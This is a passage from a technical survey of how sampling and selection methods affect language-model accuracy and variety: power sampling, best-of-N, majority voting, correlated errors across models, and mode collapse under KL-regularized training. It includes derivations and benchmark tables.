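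Power sampling has less of an advantage over voting. In the same nine comparisons, the original sampler beat a vote among 16 candidates four times, lost four times and tied once. A faster sampler by Ji and colleagues, which estimates $\zeta$ from short trial continuations, beat the vote in eight of the nine. The exception was MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the vote scored 78.9% and the faster sampler 75.8%.

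### When more sharpening raises accuracy

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derive an exact condition for when a larger $\alpha$ helps. Take one question, and let $c(y)$ be 1 if text $y$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy of power sampling is $P(\alpha) = \sum_y c(y)\, \pi_\alpha(y)$. Differentiating the definition of $\pi_\alpha$ gives

$$\frac{d\pi_\alpha(y)}{d\alpha} = \pi_\alpha(y)\left[\log p(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[\log p]\right]$$

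so a text gains probability if its log-likelihood is above the current average. Multiplying by $c(y)$ and adding up over all texts gives

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[c \log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[c]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[\log p] = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}(c, \log p)$$

The covariance is positive when correct texts tend to be more probable. Let $\mu_C$ and $\mu_I$ be the average log-likelihoods of correct and incorrect texts under $\pi_\alpha$. Then $\mathbb{E}[c \log p] = P\mu_C$ and $\mathbb{E}[\log p] = P\mu_C + (1-P)\mu_I$, and substituting these gives

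$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)(\mu_C - \mu_I)$$

In the planning example at $\alpha = 1$, the accuracy is 0.71 and the gap between the averages is 0.456. The slope is $0.71 \times 0.29 \times 0.456$, or 0.094, so raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 1.1 increases accuracy by about 0.9 percentage points. When the model is almost always right or almost always wrong, $P(1-P)$ is close to zero, so a small change in $\alpha$ makes little difference unless the gap is large.

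### The same test for rewards

The derivation uses $\log p$ only as a number attached to each text, so any other score can take its place. Suppose a selector returns text $y$ with a probability proportional to $p(y)\, e^{\lambda R(y)}$, where $R$ is a reward and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it counts. The same steps give

$$\frac{dP}{d\lambda} = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(c, R) = P(1-P)(\bar{R}_C - \bar{R}_I)$$

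where $\bar{R}_C$ and $\bar{R}_I$ are the average rewards of correct and incorrect texts under the current weighting. Power sampling is the special case $R = \log p$ and $\lambda = \alpha - 1$. One test therefore covers both kinds of selector: more selection helps as long as the correct texts have the higher average score.

Best-of-N fits the same pattern. It multiplies the probability of an output at position $u$ in the score ranking by $N u^{N-1}$, which equals $N e^{(N-1)\log u}$, so the score in the formula is $\log u$ and $\lambda$ is $N - 1$. If we treat $N$ as continuous, accuracy rises with $N$ exactly when, among the outputs best-of-N returns at that $N$, correct ones have a higher average $\log u$ than wrong ones. This holds whether the ranking comes from a reward model or from likelihood.

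A scorer can pass this test on ordinary samples and fail it later, because selection changes which texts count. Xiao and colleagues show that the gap in log-likelihood changes at the rate

$$\frac{d(\mu_C - \mu_I)}{d\alpha} = \sigma_C^2 - \sigma_I^2$$

where $\sigma_C^2$ and $\sigma_I^2$ are the variances of log-likelihood among correct and incorrect texts. If the incorrect texts vary more, the gap shrinks. Suppose log-likelihoods are normally distributed in both groups, the correct texts lead by 6 at $\alpha = 1$, and the variances are 20 and 22. The gap then falls by 2 for each unit of $\alpha$ and reaches zero at $\alpha = 4$, after which more sharpening lowers accuracy. Accuracy in best-of-N rises and then falls for the same reason when wrong candidates have more variable scores.

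Meng and colleagues added another score to power sampling. They measured the layer at which the network's prediction of each token settles, averaged this over the text, and multiplied $p(y)^\alpha$ by an exponential of the average. Predictions settled in slightly deeper layers in correct solutions. The signal was weak, but adding it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 from 74.8% to 76.7%.

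### Different questions need different powers

Xiao and colleagues ran power sampling on 20 questions from MATH500 with $\alpha$ set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Accuracy on one question was highest at 16, while another already had perfect accuracy at 2. The best single setting, 2, scored an average of 13 percentage points lower than using the best $\alpha$ for each question, and the usual setting, 4, scored 17 points lower. Some of this gap is probably noise, because the highest of five uncertain estimates tends to be too high.

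Their method adjusts $\alpha$ separately for each question, using agreement among the samples because the correct answers aren't available. It raises $\alpha$ if popular answers tend to have higher log-likelihoods and reduces it if they tend to have lower ones. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 81.4% on MATH500, compared with 74.8% for power sampling at a fixed $\alpha$. But it draws up to 12 samples and takes a vote, while the fixed version returns one text. Since a vote among 16 ordinary samples from the same model scored 78.9% in Ji and colleagues' tests, voting may explain much of the gain. The adjustment can also go wrong when the most popular answer is incorrect.

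### Scoring the reasoning and the answer together

PiCSAR, the method proposed by Leang and colleagues, ranks each candidate by the joint likelihood of its reasoning $r$ and its final answer $a$:

$$\log p(r \mid x) + \log p(a \mid r, x)$$

Ordinary likelihood reranking already includes the answer's tokens, but PiCSAR calculates the answer's likelihood separately, after adding an instruction to state the final answer. This measures how firmly the reasoning leads to that answer, without the influence of any surrounding text.

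With six candidates from Llama-3.1-8B, PiCSAR scored 53.3% on MATH500 and majority voting scored 46.3%. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output scored 61.1% with PiCSAR and 47.8% with majority voting, a difference of four problems out of 30. Across three reasoning models and seven benchmarks, PiCSAR beat majority voting in 19 of 21 comparisons.

Most of this comes from the likelihood of the reasoning. Selecting by that term alone scored 53.1% with Llama and 57.8% with the Qwen model on the same tests. The reasoning term adds up log-probabilities over hundreds of tokens and the answer term over only a few, so the answer term mostly matters when the reasoning scores are close. The answer term may help most when there are more candidates. With 32 candidates, PiCSAR rose to 53.9% with Llama on MATH500, while the reasoning term alone fell to 51.5%.

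These results seem to contradict those of Ji and colleagues, who found that the vote usually beat likelihood. One possible reason is that six candidates are few for a vote. Leang and colleagues also sampled from Llama with top-p set to 0.6, which excludes improbable tokens and probably most of the strange short texts that likelihood reranking wrongly selects. Their vote may have been unusually weak too. On AIME 2025 it did worse than an average single sample for all three reasoning models, whereas Montgomery and colleagues found a large gain from voting on that test. Some results in the appendix of *PiCSAR* are higher than the coverage of the same candidates, which is impossible, so small differences in the paper deserve little weight.

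### Why correct solutions might be more probable

A model may give correct texts higher probability than wrong ones, although nothing in its definition requires this. A plausible explanation is that a sound solution constrains what comes next. Once an equation is set up correctly, few continuations are consistent with it, so most later tokens are easy to predict. There are many ways to make a mistake, so each particular mistake may have a low probability. Training data also contains many correct solutions to common types of problem.

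Leang and colleagues found that candidates with above-median likelihood for both reasoning and answer were correct 71.7% of the time, compared with 31.6% for those below both medians. Much of this difference may be due to question difficulty, because easy questions tend to have short, probable solutions that are also correct. Selection compares solutions to the same question, and the effect there is smaller. For five models on MATH500, the highest-ranked of six candidates was correct 4 to 9 percentage points more often than the lowest-ranked.

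Length also explains some of that. With Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-ranked solutions averaged 16 sentences and the lowest-ranked 65. Very long solutions often repeat the same steps without making progress, so a bias toward short ones can help, but it would hurt on a problem that needs a long solution.

Favoring likely texts can also lower accuracy when correct solutions can be written in many more ways than wrong ones. Suppose 60% of a model's probability goes to correct solutions, spread equally over 600 texts, and 40% goes to wrong ones, spread equally over 40 texts. Each correct text has a probability of 0.1% and each wrong one 1%. If all the correct texts share the same final answer, a vote with enough samples returns it. With $\alpha = 2$, the correct texts have a total weight of $600 \times 0.001^2 = 0.0006$ and the wrong ones $40 \times 0.01^2 = 0.004$, so accuracy falls from 60% to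 13%. This could happen when wrong solutions follow a standard template and correct ones vary in wording.

A single mistake may also barely change a text's likelihood. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* gives an example in which the model must find which of five students had the greatest average speed. Power sampling chose a text containing a correct program for the calculation, followed by an invented output that names Carla instead of Evelyn. The rest of the solution can be highly probable, and the few wrong tokens are only a small part of the total.

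### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal result has the form $p(y)\, e^{\lambda R(y)}$, where a weaker penalty means a larger $\lambda$. If the reward is log-likelihood, this is the power distribution. This kind of weighting only redistributes probability among texts the original model could already write, so researchers call it sharpening.

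Several measurements suggest that GRPO does much the same in practice. Karan and Du calculated the likelihood of a GRPO-trained model's solutions under the original model. They were concentrated where that likelihood was highest, even more so than solutions from power sampling. GRPO was better with one attempt per problem, but with many attempts the original model solved more MATH500 problems at least once. Training had made good solutions more frequent but some rare correct ones harder to find.

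Ji and colleagues measured the loss of variety by drawing eight solutions to each of 100 MATH500 problems and counting how often answers repeated. The repetition rate was 58.3% at low temperature, 62.5% with their power sampler and 83.3% after GRPO. Selection also helps less after training. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, a vote among 16 samples raised accuracy on MATH500 from 36.2% to 46.2%. The version trained with reinforcement learning scored 49.2% with a single sample, and neither voting nor likelihood reranking improved on this score. The original power sampler added 0.2 points and the faster one 1.0.

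This is good evidence of sharpening in small models trained on one collection of mathematics problems, but weaker evidence about leading models, whose training is much longer and more varied. Repeated training can build on solutions that were once extremely rare, and learning from one problem may make new solutions to another possible. A coverage test with a few hundred attempts cannot distinguish a solution the original model would write once in a million attempts from one it would never write.

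## Hard questions on which the majority is wrong

With enough samples, a majority vote returns the answer that a model gives most often. Voting therefore removes the model's occasional mistakes when that answer is right, but it also removes occasional correct answers when the most common answer is wrong.

### What voting does to a probability

Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose each candidate is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. For an odd number of votes $n$, the vote is right with probability

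$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If $p$ is 60%, a majority vote of five is right 68% of the time and a vote of 101 is right 98% of the time. If $p$ is 40%, the same votes are right 32% and 2% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, known as the jury theorem, in 1785.

*Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues that voting breaks down when there are many possible answers, because the votes scatter. That is true if an answer needs more than half the votes to win. But if the answer with the most votes wins, scattering among the wrong answers can help. With enough samples, a correct answer with a probability of 30% beats five wrong answers with 14% each, but loses to a single wrong answer with 35%. A single sample is right 30% of the time in both cases, so we can't predict whether voting will work from average accuracy without knowing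 how often the mistakes coincide.

The more probable answer may need many votes to pull ahead reliably. If two answers have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ that differ by $\Delta$, the lead after $N$ votes averages $N\Delta$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N(p_1 + p_2 - \Delta^2)}$. The average lead reaches two standard deviations at

$$N = \frac{4(p_1 + p_2 - \Delta^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

which is about 65 votes for 30% against 14%, and about 1,000 for 35% against 30%.

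A small vote can help on a question that a large vote gets wrong. Suppose one wrong answer appears in 35% of samples, the correct answer appears in 30%, and the remaining 35% are mistakes that never repeat. A single sample is right 30% of the time. A vote over 16 samples is right about 40% of the time, because the one-off mistakes no longer win. Accuracy then falls to about 31% with 64 samples, 16% with 256 and 2% with 1,000.

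### Mistakes that samples and models share

A model tends to repeat its mistakes. *ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026) found that a model's solutions to a question fall into a few clusters, each with its own final answer. A majority vote picks the largest cluster.

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this by pairing every sample from one model with every sample from another. It divides the number of pairs that share a wrong answer by the number in which at least one sample is wrong. If half of each model's samples are wrong and all the wrong samples give the same answer, the ratio is 1/3. If each model's wrong samples are instead spread evenly over the same three wrong answers, the ratio is 1/9.

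Real models often share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known link. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this, since good models would give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong.

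In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. If $n$ forecasters have equally large errors with correlation $\rho$, their average is as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth only 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, and at 0.2 three people would be worth 2.1. The human figure comes from other research, so the two may not be strictly comparable.

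### The limit of ever more votes

In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) estimated how accurate a vote would be with unlimited samples. They generated at least 80 answers per problem with each of 11 models and checked whether the most common answer was correct. The table shows results for four of the models.

| Model | AIME 2025, one sample | AIME 2025, limit | GPQA Diamond, one sample | GPQA Diamond, limit |
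|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.4 | 90.0 | 64.2 | 72.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 64.3 | 83.3 | 65.8 | 72.7 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.0 | 73.3 | 58.4 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 85.8 | 90.0 | 72.0 | 73.2 |

The limit was higher than the single-sample accuracy for every model on every reported test. These are averages over whole benchmarks, however, and voting could help or hurt on individual problems. On one AIME problem, GPT-OSS-20B gave the correct answer in only 17 of 85 attempts (20%), but the vote was still right because the mistakes were spread across different answers. On another, it was correct in 14 of 85 attempts, and a wrong answer won the vote. Phi-4-reasoning's majority answer was wrong on a problem that the model answered correctly 28% of the time.

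The winning answer in that last case was 60671, although AIME answers never exceed 999. Discarding impossible answers before the vote might have let the correct one win.

Such a filter would not help on the problem whose answer is 735, because neither GPT-OSS-20B nor Phi-4-reasoning found that answer in a combined 245 attempts. Both most often answered 147, so a vote across the two models would also fail. On the problem where GPT-OSS-20B's most common answer was wrong despite 14 correct attempts, however, Phi-4-reasoning's most common answer was correct. Giving GPT-OSS-20B 70% of the votes and Phi-4-reasoning 30% raised the limit on AIME 2025 to 93.3%.

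Choosing such weights requires problems with known answers. When Komiyama and colleagues chose weights on AIME 2024 and tested them on AIME 2025, the mixture did at least as well as its best member in 106 of 165 combinations of three models.

They also found a way to approach the limit with fewer samples. Their program keeps sampling until the leading answer is sufficiently likely to be the model's most common one, so it stops early when the first few samples agree. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH500, an average of about 10 samples per problem did as well as a fixed 100 samples.

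### When voting hurts most questions but raises the average

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) counted the questions on which voting makes a model less accurate. The study used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, with 64 samples per question from two small models that don't use long reasoning. Bahuguna formed the hypotheses on 47 questions and registered them publicly before testing them on the other 151. The table covers all 198 questions.

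| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy of one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a vote among 64 | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average if the total gains exceed the total losses. Suppose voting lowers the chance of a correct answer from 20% to 5% on six questions out of ten, and raises it from 55% to 85% on the other four. The average then rises from 34% to 37%.

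With four options, voting over many samples can raise accuracy on a question by more than it can lower it. A correct answer that loses the vote must have a probability below 50%, so the loss is less than 50 points. A correct answer can win with a probability just above 25%, for a gain of almost 75 points.

The count of harmed questions includes every drop in accuracy, however small. A question that the model gets right 2% of the time counts as harmed if voting lowers this to zero, though so small a drop hardly matters in practice. The rise in the average is also unreliable. On the 151 test questions, Qwen scored 31.8% both with and without voting. Llama rose from 25.2% to 30.5%, but its single samples were barely better than guessing.

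### Why agreement and confidence did not help

If a program could identify in advance the questions where voting would lower accuracy, it could use a single sample for those and voting for the rest. Bahuguna estimates that choosing the best number of samples for each question would improve on a single sample by 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. Bahuguna looked for a signal that could be used to make this choice without access to the correct answers.

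The first was agreement. The program drew eight samples and returned the shared answer if at least six agreed. Otherwise it took a vote among 64. This saved about a third of the samples, but accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the full vote for both models. It could hardly have beaten the full vote by much, because when six of eight samples agree, a vote among 64 will usually return the same answer.

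When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority answer was correct 52.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% when between half and three quarters agreed and 33.9% when fewer did. High agreement was therefore a good sign for Qwen, but the majority was still wrong almost half the time. For Llama, the figures were 28.6%, 33.3% and 30.4%, so agreement was essentially no guide to whether the answer was right. Bahuguna has no explanation for this.

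The second signal was the model's average uncertainty about the next token. Qwen's solutions averaged 602 tokens, and only one token in each solution was the letter of the chosen option. Leaving that token out changed the average uncertainty from 0.2232 to 0.2237, so the signal mostly measured how predictable the wording was.

For the third signal, Bahuguna used only the answer token, comparing the probability of the chosen letter with that of the next most probable option. Even when a sample disagreed with the majority, the model typically favored the sample's letter by hundreds of millions to one, probably because the preceding reasoning had already settled the answer.

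When Bahuguna pooled all the questions, this margin exceeded a high threshold for 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of wrong ones. But among samples for the same question, correct ones exceeded the threshold slightly less often, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The margin might help a little in predicting which questions a model can answer, but a selector has to choose among conflicting answers to the same question.

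The first version of the paper concluded from the first two signals that confidence doesn't track correctness. Bahuguna has withdrawn this as a general claim because the two signals failed for different reasons. It is still unknown whether the results extend to reasoning models, because the three Bahuguna tried were unavailable or too expensive to test properly.

### Overriding the vote

A program can also take the vote first and then look for reasons to change the result. Ma and Zhang (*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, 2026) tested this on 150 problems from five recent mathematics competitions. They used three open reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-30B and R1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

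A vote among 16 responses was right in 78.4% of cases, and coverage, the share of cases where at least one response was correct, was 87.7%. The correct answer was therefore among the responses in only 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong. In the other 57%, even a perfect selector would have failed, and only a method that produces new answers could help.

Ma and Zhang call any change to the voted answer an override. An override is a rescue if it replaces a wrong answer with a correct one, and a regression if it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. With $R$ rescues and $D$ regressions among $N$ cases, accuracy changes by

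$$\Delta A = \frac{R - D}{N}$$

Replacing one wrong answer with another makes no difference.

They compared three sources of new answers. In the first, the same model solved the problem eight more times. In the second, it wrote eight Python programs to calculate the answer, and a computer ran them. In the third, another model solved the problem eight times. An override required a minimum number of the eight to agree on a new answer. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with separate results for when the other model was more accurate than the first and when it was less accurate.

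| Agreement required | Same model again | Programs | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | +0.7 | +2.1 | +8.6 | −1.2 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.1 | +2.6 | +5.0 | −0.7 |
| 7 of 8 | 0 | +2.5 | +3.2 | +0.2 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | +1.7 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

Solving the problem eight more times with the same model helped little, as expected, because the new solutions came from the same distribution. When the original vote was wrong, at least five of the new solutions agreed on a different answer only 4.5% of the time. They confirmed the wrong answer 31% of the time, and in most cases they disagreed with one another.

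Programs probably helped because they often solve a problem differently, for example by trying every possibility. At a threshold of five, they produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 cases. At six, they produced 2.59 rescues and no regressions. Running the code also seems to matter. In a smaller test, GPT-OSS-20B's programs changed the vote on five questions and raised accuracy by 3.3 points. When the model predicted the output of the same programs instead, its predictions never changed the vote.

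Adding a more accurate second model did not clearly beat using that model alone. R1-8B scored 69.6% by vote, and overrides from Qwen3-30B raised this to 83.6% at best. A vote among the same eight Qwen responses scored 84.0% without R1-8B, so the 16 responses from R1-8B added nothing. Combining GPT-OSS-20B with Qwen3-30B scored 86.0%, compared with 84.2% for a vote among 16 Qwen responses, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

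Requiring more agreement reduced both rescues and regressions, but did not always make the remaining overrides more reliable. With a more accurate second model, 84% of overrides were rescues at an agreement threshold of seven, compared with 54% at eight. The 54% figure is based on only five questions.

### Finding a correct minority

When the correct answer is present but outvoted, a selector has to pick it without overturning too many correct majorities. He, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Minority Sentinel*, studied debates among three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 1,754 questions. The debates ended two against one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 25.5% of these. Always siding with the minority would have lowered overall accuracy by 19 points.

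They trained a small classifier to decide when to side with the minority. It used 22 features of the debate, such as how often the models changed their answers and whether the minority introduced new arguments. They also asked GPT-4o to read the debates and choose.

| Method | Correct changes | Wrong changes | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |

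The judge found more correct minority answers, but it overturned too many majorities. He and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o sharing the debaters' blind spots. The classifier's gain is somewhat inflated, because they tuned its threshold separately for each benchmark on the same questions they used to measure the gain. With the best single threshold for all benchmarks, the gain was 1.08 points.

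Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, compare solutions at the step where they diverge. Their program merges matching steps into a tree. A language model then reads the next few steps of each branch and picks the better supported one. They trained this model on examples in which the popular branch was sometimes wrong, so that it would not simply follow the majority. The table shows how often each method returned the correct answer when the majority was right and when only a minority was right.

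| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing branches | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |
| Judging whole solutions | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Solving the problem again | 76.9 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 3.6 |

Whether a method helps depends on how common correct majorities are relative to correct minorities. On GSM8K, comparing branches loses 2.7% of the correct majorities and recovers 65.4% of the correct minorities, so it helps as long as there are fewer than 24 correct majorities for every correct minority. On AMC, a set of competition problems, the limit is about 10 to one. Judging whole solutions on GSM8K would help only if correct minorities outnumbered correct majorities.

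The AMC percentages appear to come from about a dozen cases, so they are probably very uncertain. The benefit also shrank with better models. On GSM8K, comparing branches beat the vote by 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but by only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't help when every solution makes the same mistake.

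Cai and colleagues tried to recover correct minority answers using only the model's own outputs and internal activity. Most ways of directly correcting the vote failed, but starting from the vote and cautiously adding other evidence recovered some of the lost answers.

### Evidence from stronger models

Stronger models are right more often, but their remaining mistakes can be very consistent. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, with five samples per question. The leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of questions. When they were wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer in all five samples, so voting could not correct most of these mistakes. Voting raised each leading model's accuracy by less than two points. For GPT-5, it corrected 18 wrong answers and did not change any right answers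 to wrong ones.

Small models gained more, between 3.9 and 4.9 points, but with a greater risk of losing correct answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, voting corrected the answers to 98 questions and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 58.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found a similar pattern for models that search documents before answering. Each model answered 200 questions ten times. The last two columns show the results when a program answers only if three runs agree.

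| Model | One run | Vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

For three of the four models, agreement was much more useful for deciding when to answer than for choosing an answer. These models were right far more often than the small ones in the GPQA study, so their agreed answers were usually correct. Mehta classifies 61% of Claude's errors as consistent, compared with 25% of Llama's, which may explain why Llama gained the most from voting. Some of these errors were only differences in wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

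Even as a filter, agreement can miss most errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, each worded in several equivalent ways. A filter that accepted only consistent answers passed 90% of the questions and 60% of the errors, so it reduced the error rate by a third. In 77.7% of the errors that passed, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question. A stricter filter barely helped, and requiring the two models to agree also did little because they often made the same mistakes.

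## Originality and variety in creative writing

A request for a joke has many good answers. Choosing the most typical one can produce a conventional joke, and it can also give many readers the same joke. Either problem can occur without the other. If a website sent every visitor the same original joke, it would be repetitive. Sending each visitor a different knock-knock joke would fix the repetition, but the jokes would still be conventional.

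Suppose a model tells one joke 40% of the time and three others 20% of the time each. If 1,000 people ask for a joke and each gets one sample, about 400 of them get the most common joke. If a program instead draws 100 samples for each person and returns the most frequent joke, about 990 of them get it. Best-of-N can be just as repetitive. If a reward model gives its highest score to one of the rarer jokes, best-of-16 returns that joke whenever it is among the 16 candidates, which happens 97% of the time. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) similarly argues that when people use one model both to propose ideas and to rank them, their choices become correlated.

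Some measures of variety miss this effect. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), choosing the better of two candidates slightly raised the ratio of distinct words to total words, from 10.0% to 10.3% in one setup. But the outputs answered different requests, so the ratio doesn't measure how similar the answers to one request are.

### Familiar text in human ratings

Voting and reward models may favour similar texts, because reward models learn from human ratings and people tend to like what is familiar and easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, looked for this typicality bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same request with equal correctness ratings, and calculated each response's log-likelihood per token under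 a base model, a language model not yet trained as a chatbot.

The more probable response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Zhang, Yu and colleagues modeled the reward as

$$R(x, y) = R_{\text{true}}(x, y) + \alpha \log p(y \mid x)$$

where $R_{\text{true}}$ is true quality, $p$ is the base model's distribution and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, with a standard error of 0.07 in both cases. Moving the difference in log-likelihood from one standard deviation below zero to one above raised a response's chance of the higher rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

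They also checked four other preference datasets with five base models, which gave the preferred response the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. This is weaker evidence, because the comparison doesn't hold quality constant and GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable, so some of the estimated bias could be a preference for clearer writing.

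### How training turns the bias into a higher power

Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model ideally makes each text's probability proportional to $p(y)\, e^{\lambda R(y)}$, and a short derivation shows why. If $\pi$ is the trained model's distribution and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[R(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

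Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is $-\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi$ and the distribution proportional to $p(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so that distribution is the best possible result, with $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Putting in the biased reward turns $e^{\alpha \log p(y)/\beta}$ into $p(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, which gives

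$$\pi^*(y) \propto p(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes the power $\gamma$ greater than one. Among texts of equal true quality, the resulting distribution is the one that power sampling targets. If the four jokes are equally funny, a power of 2 raises the share of the most common one from 40% to 57%, and a power of 4 raises it to 84%.

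The measured values of $\alpha$ can't be used directly in this formula, because they apply to the log-likelihood per token and the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole text. For a text of $T$ tokens, the power is $1 + \alpha/(\beta T)$. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and 100 tokens, the power is 1.06 if $\beta = 0.1$ and 6.7 if $\beta = 0.001$, so the bias could have a weak or a very strong effect, depending on the penalty $\beta$.

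A reward model trained on such ratings would probably learn the same bias. If candidates had equal true quality, it would rank them by likelihood, and best-of-N would pick the same output as likelihood reranking. A high reward may be partly a typicality score, so reward models and consensus rules may differ less than they seem to. But in experiments by Yu, Wu and Block, selecting by reward and selecting by familiarity gave very different accuracy.

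### Loss of variety without biased raters

Researchers use the term mode collapse for a model's tendency to produce only a few of the many good answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual training objective can cause this even if raters have no bias. The ideal result of training implies that for any two outputs,

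$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)} + \frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Suppose two jokes are equally probable under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1. With $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, training makes the joke with the higher reward $e^{100}$ times as probable as the other. Even if the difference in reward is just noise, the trained model would tell only one of the jokes.

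If the rewards are exactly equal, the last term is zero and the ratio stays the same as in the base model. The joke with a 40% share remains twice as probable as each of the others, however weak the penalty is. A rarer joke becomes equally probable only if its reward is higher by $\beta \log 2$, which is just 0.0007 at $\beta = 0.001$.

Noise in the rewards could favour any of the jokes, while typicality bias favours the most familiar one. Both explanations can hold at once, because a weak penalty greatly magnifies a small bias.

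GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the reward of every output that scores above some threshold. They pick one good output $z$ and give each good output $y$ the reward

$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta\left[\log p(z) - \log p(y)\right]$$

With this correction, $p(y)$ cancels in the ideal distribution, so all good outputs become equally probable and each of the four jokes gets 25%. Typicality bias adds a multiple of log-likelihood to the reward, and the correction subtracts such a multiple. The correction reportedly improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules.

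Rewards can't explain all of the lost variety, because much of it disappears earlier in training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the diversity of poems at each stage of training of Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Their score is 100% minus the average similarity of the poems' embeddings. It fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies, and to 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the loss came before the preference stage. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) also found a drop at every stage for a different model, OLMo-2-7B. They measured diversity by giving a base model the responses one after another, since similar responses become easier to predict.

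However, some of a base model's variety may be worthless. When researchers at the University of Hamburg compared stories by different OLMo models, they left out the base model because it did not write coherent stories.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

In verbalized sampling, the user tries to recover lost variety by asking for several responses at once, such as five jokes about coffee, each with its probability. The most probable reply to a request for one joke may be a particular joke, but the most probable reply to a request for five is a set of different jokes. The model writes the stated probabilities as part of its text, so they may not match its actual token probabilities.

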